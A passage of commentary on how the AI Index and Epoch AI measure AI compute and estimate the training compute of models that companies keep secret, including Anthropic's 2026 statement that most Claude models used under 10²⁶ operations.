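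Epoch infers the stock from revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Its figures for Nvidia and Google start in 2022, but those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024, so some of the growth in 2024 came from counting more companies. The rate also depends on the period. The chart's totals rose 4.8-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2024 and 3.3-fold the following year. They rose 31% in the third quarter of 2025 but only 3% in the fourth, probably because some data had not yet arrived. The stock is clearly growing very fast, but 3.3-fold a year is a rough average.

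### Estimating what companies keep secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models. The biggest published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and the Index team rightly warns that this probably understates the real growth. Developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for only four.

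Developers now often keep training compute secret too, but outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they typically reach, and the training time. The second uses the size of the model and its training data. A typical language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

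When the inputs for both methods are missing, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This assumes that models with similar scores took about the same number of operations to train. If a company trains more efficiently than its rivals, the estimate for its models will be too high.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute for the company's models have typically been too high. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) quotes the post as saying that many "used considerably less". A commenter there pointed out that "most"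 leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, and it gave no figures for individual models. But Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, acknowledged that the disclosure gives something away to competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also argued that regulation should apply from 10²⁵ operations rather than 10²⁶, and expected this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Both points go against the company's interests, which makes its statement easier to believe.

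The models in question are too recent for the 2026 edition, so the statement doesn't show that any figure in it is wrong. But it does weaken one of the chapter's highlights, where the team says that companies have stopped reporting parameter counts, unlike training compute, "which can be estimated independently". An estimate based on known hardware is fairly independent, but one based on benchmark scores can't show that a company has learned to reach the same scores with less computing power. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, not just to more computing power.

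In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason, write code or act as an assistant. These figures would let the Index follow progress at two leading companies without relying on benchmarks, though they don't show how much computing power each model took.
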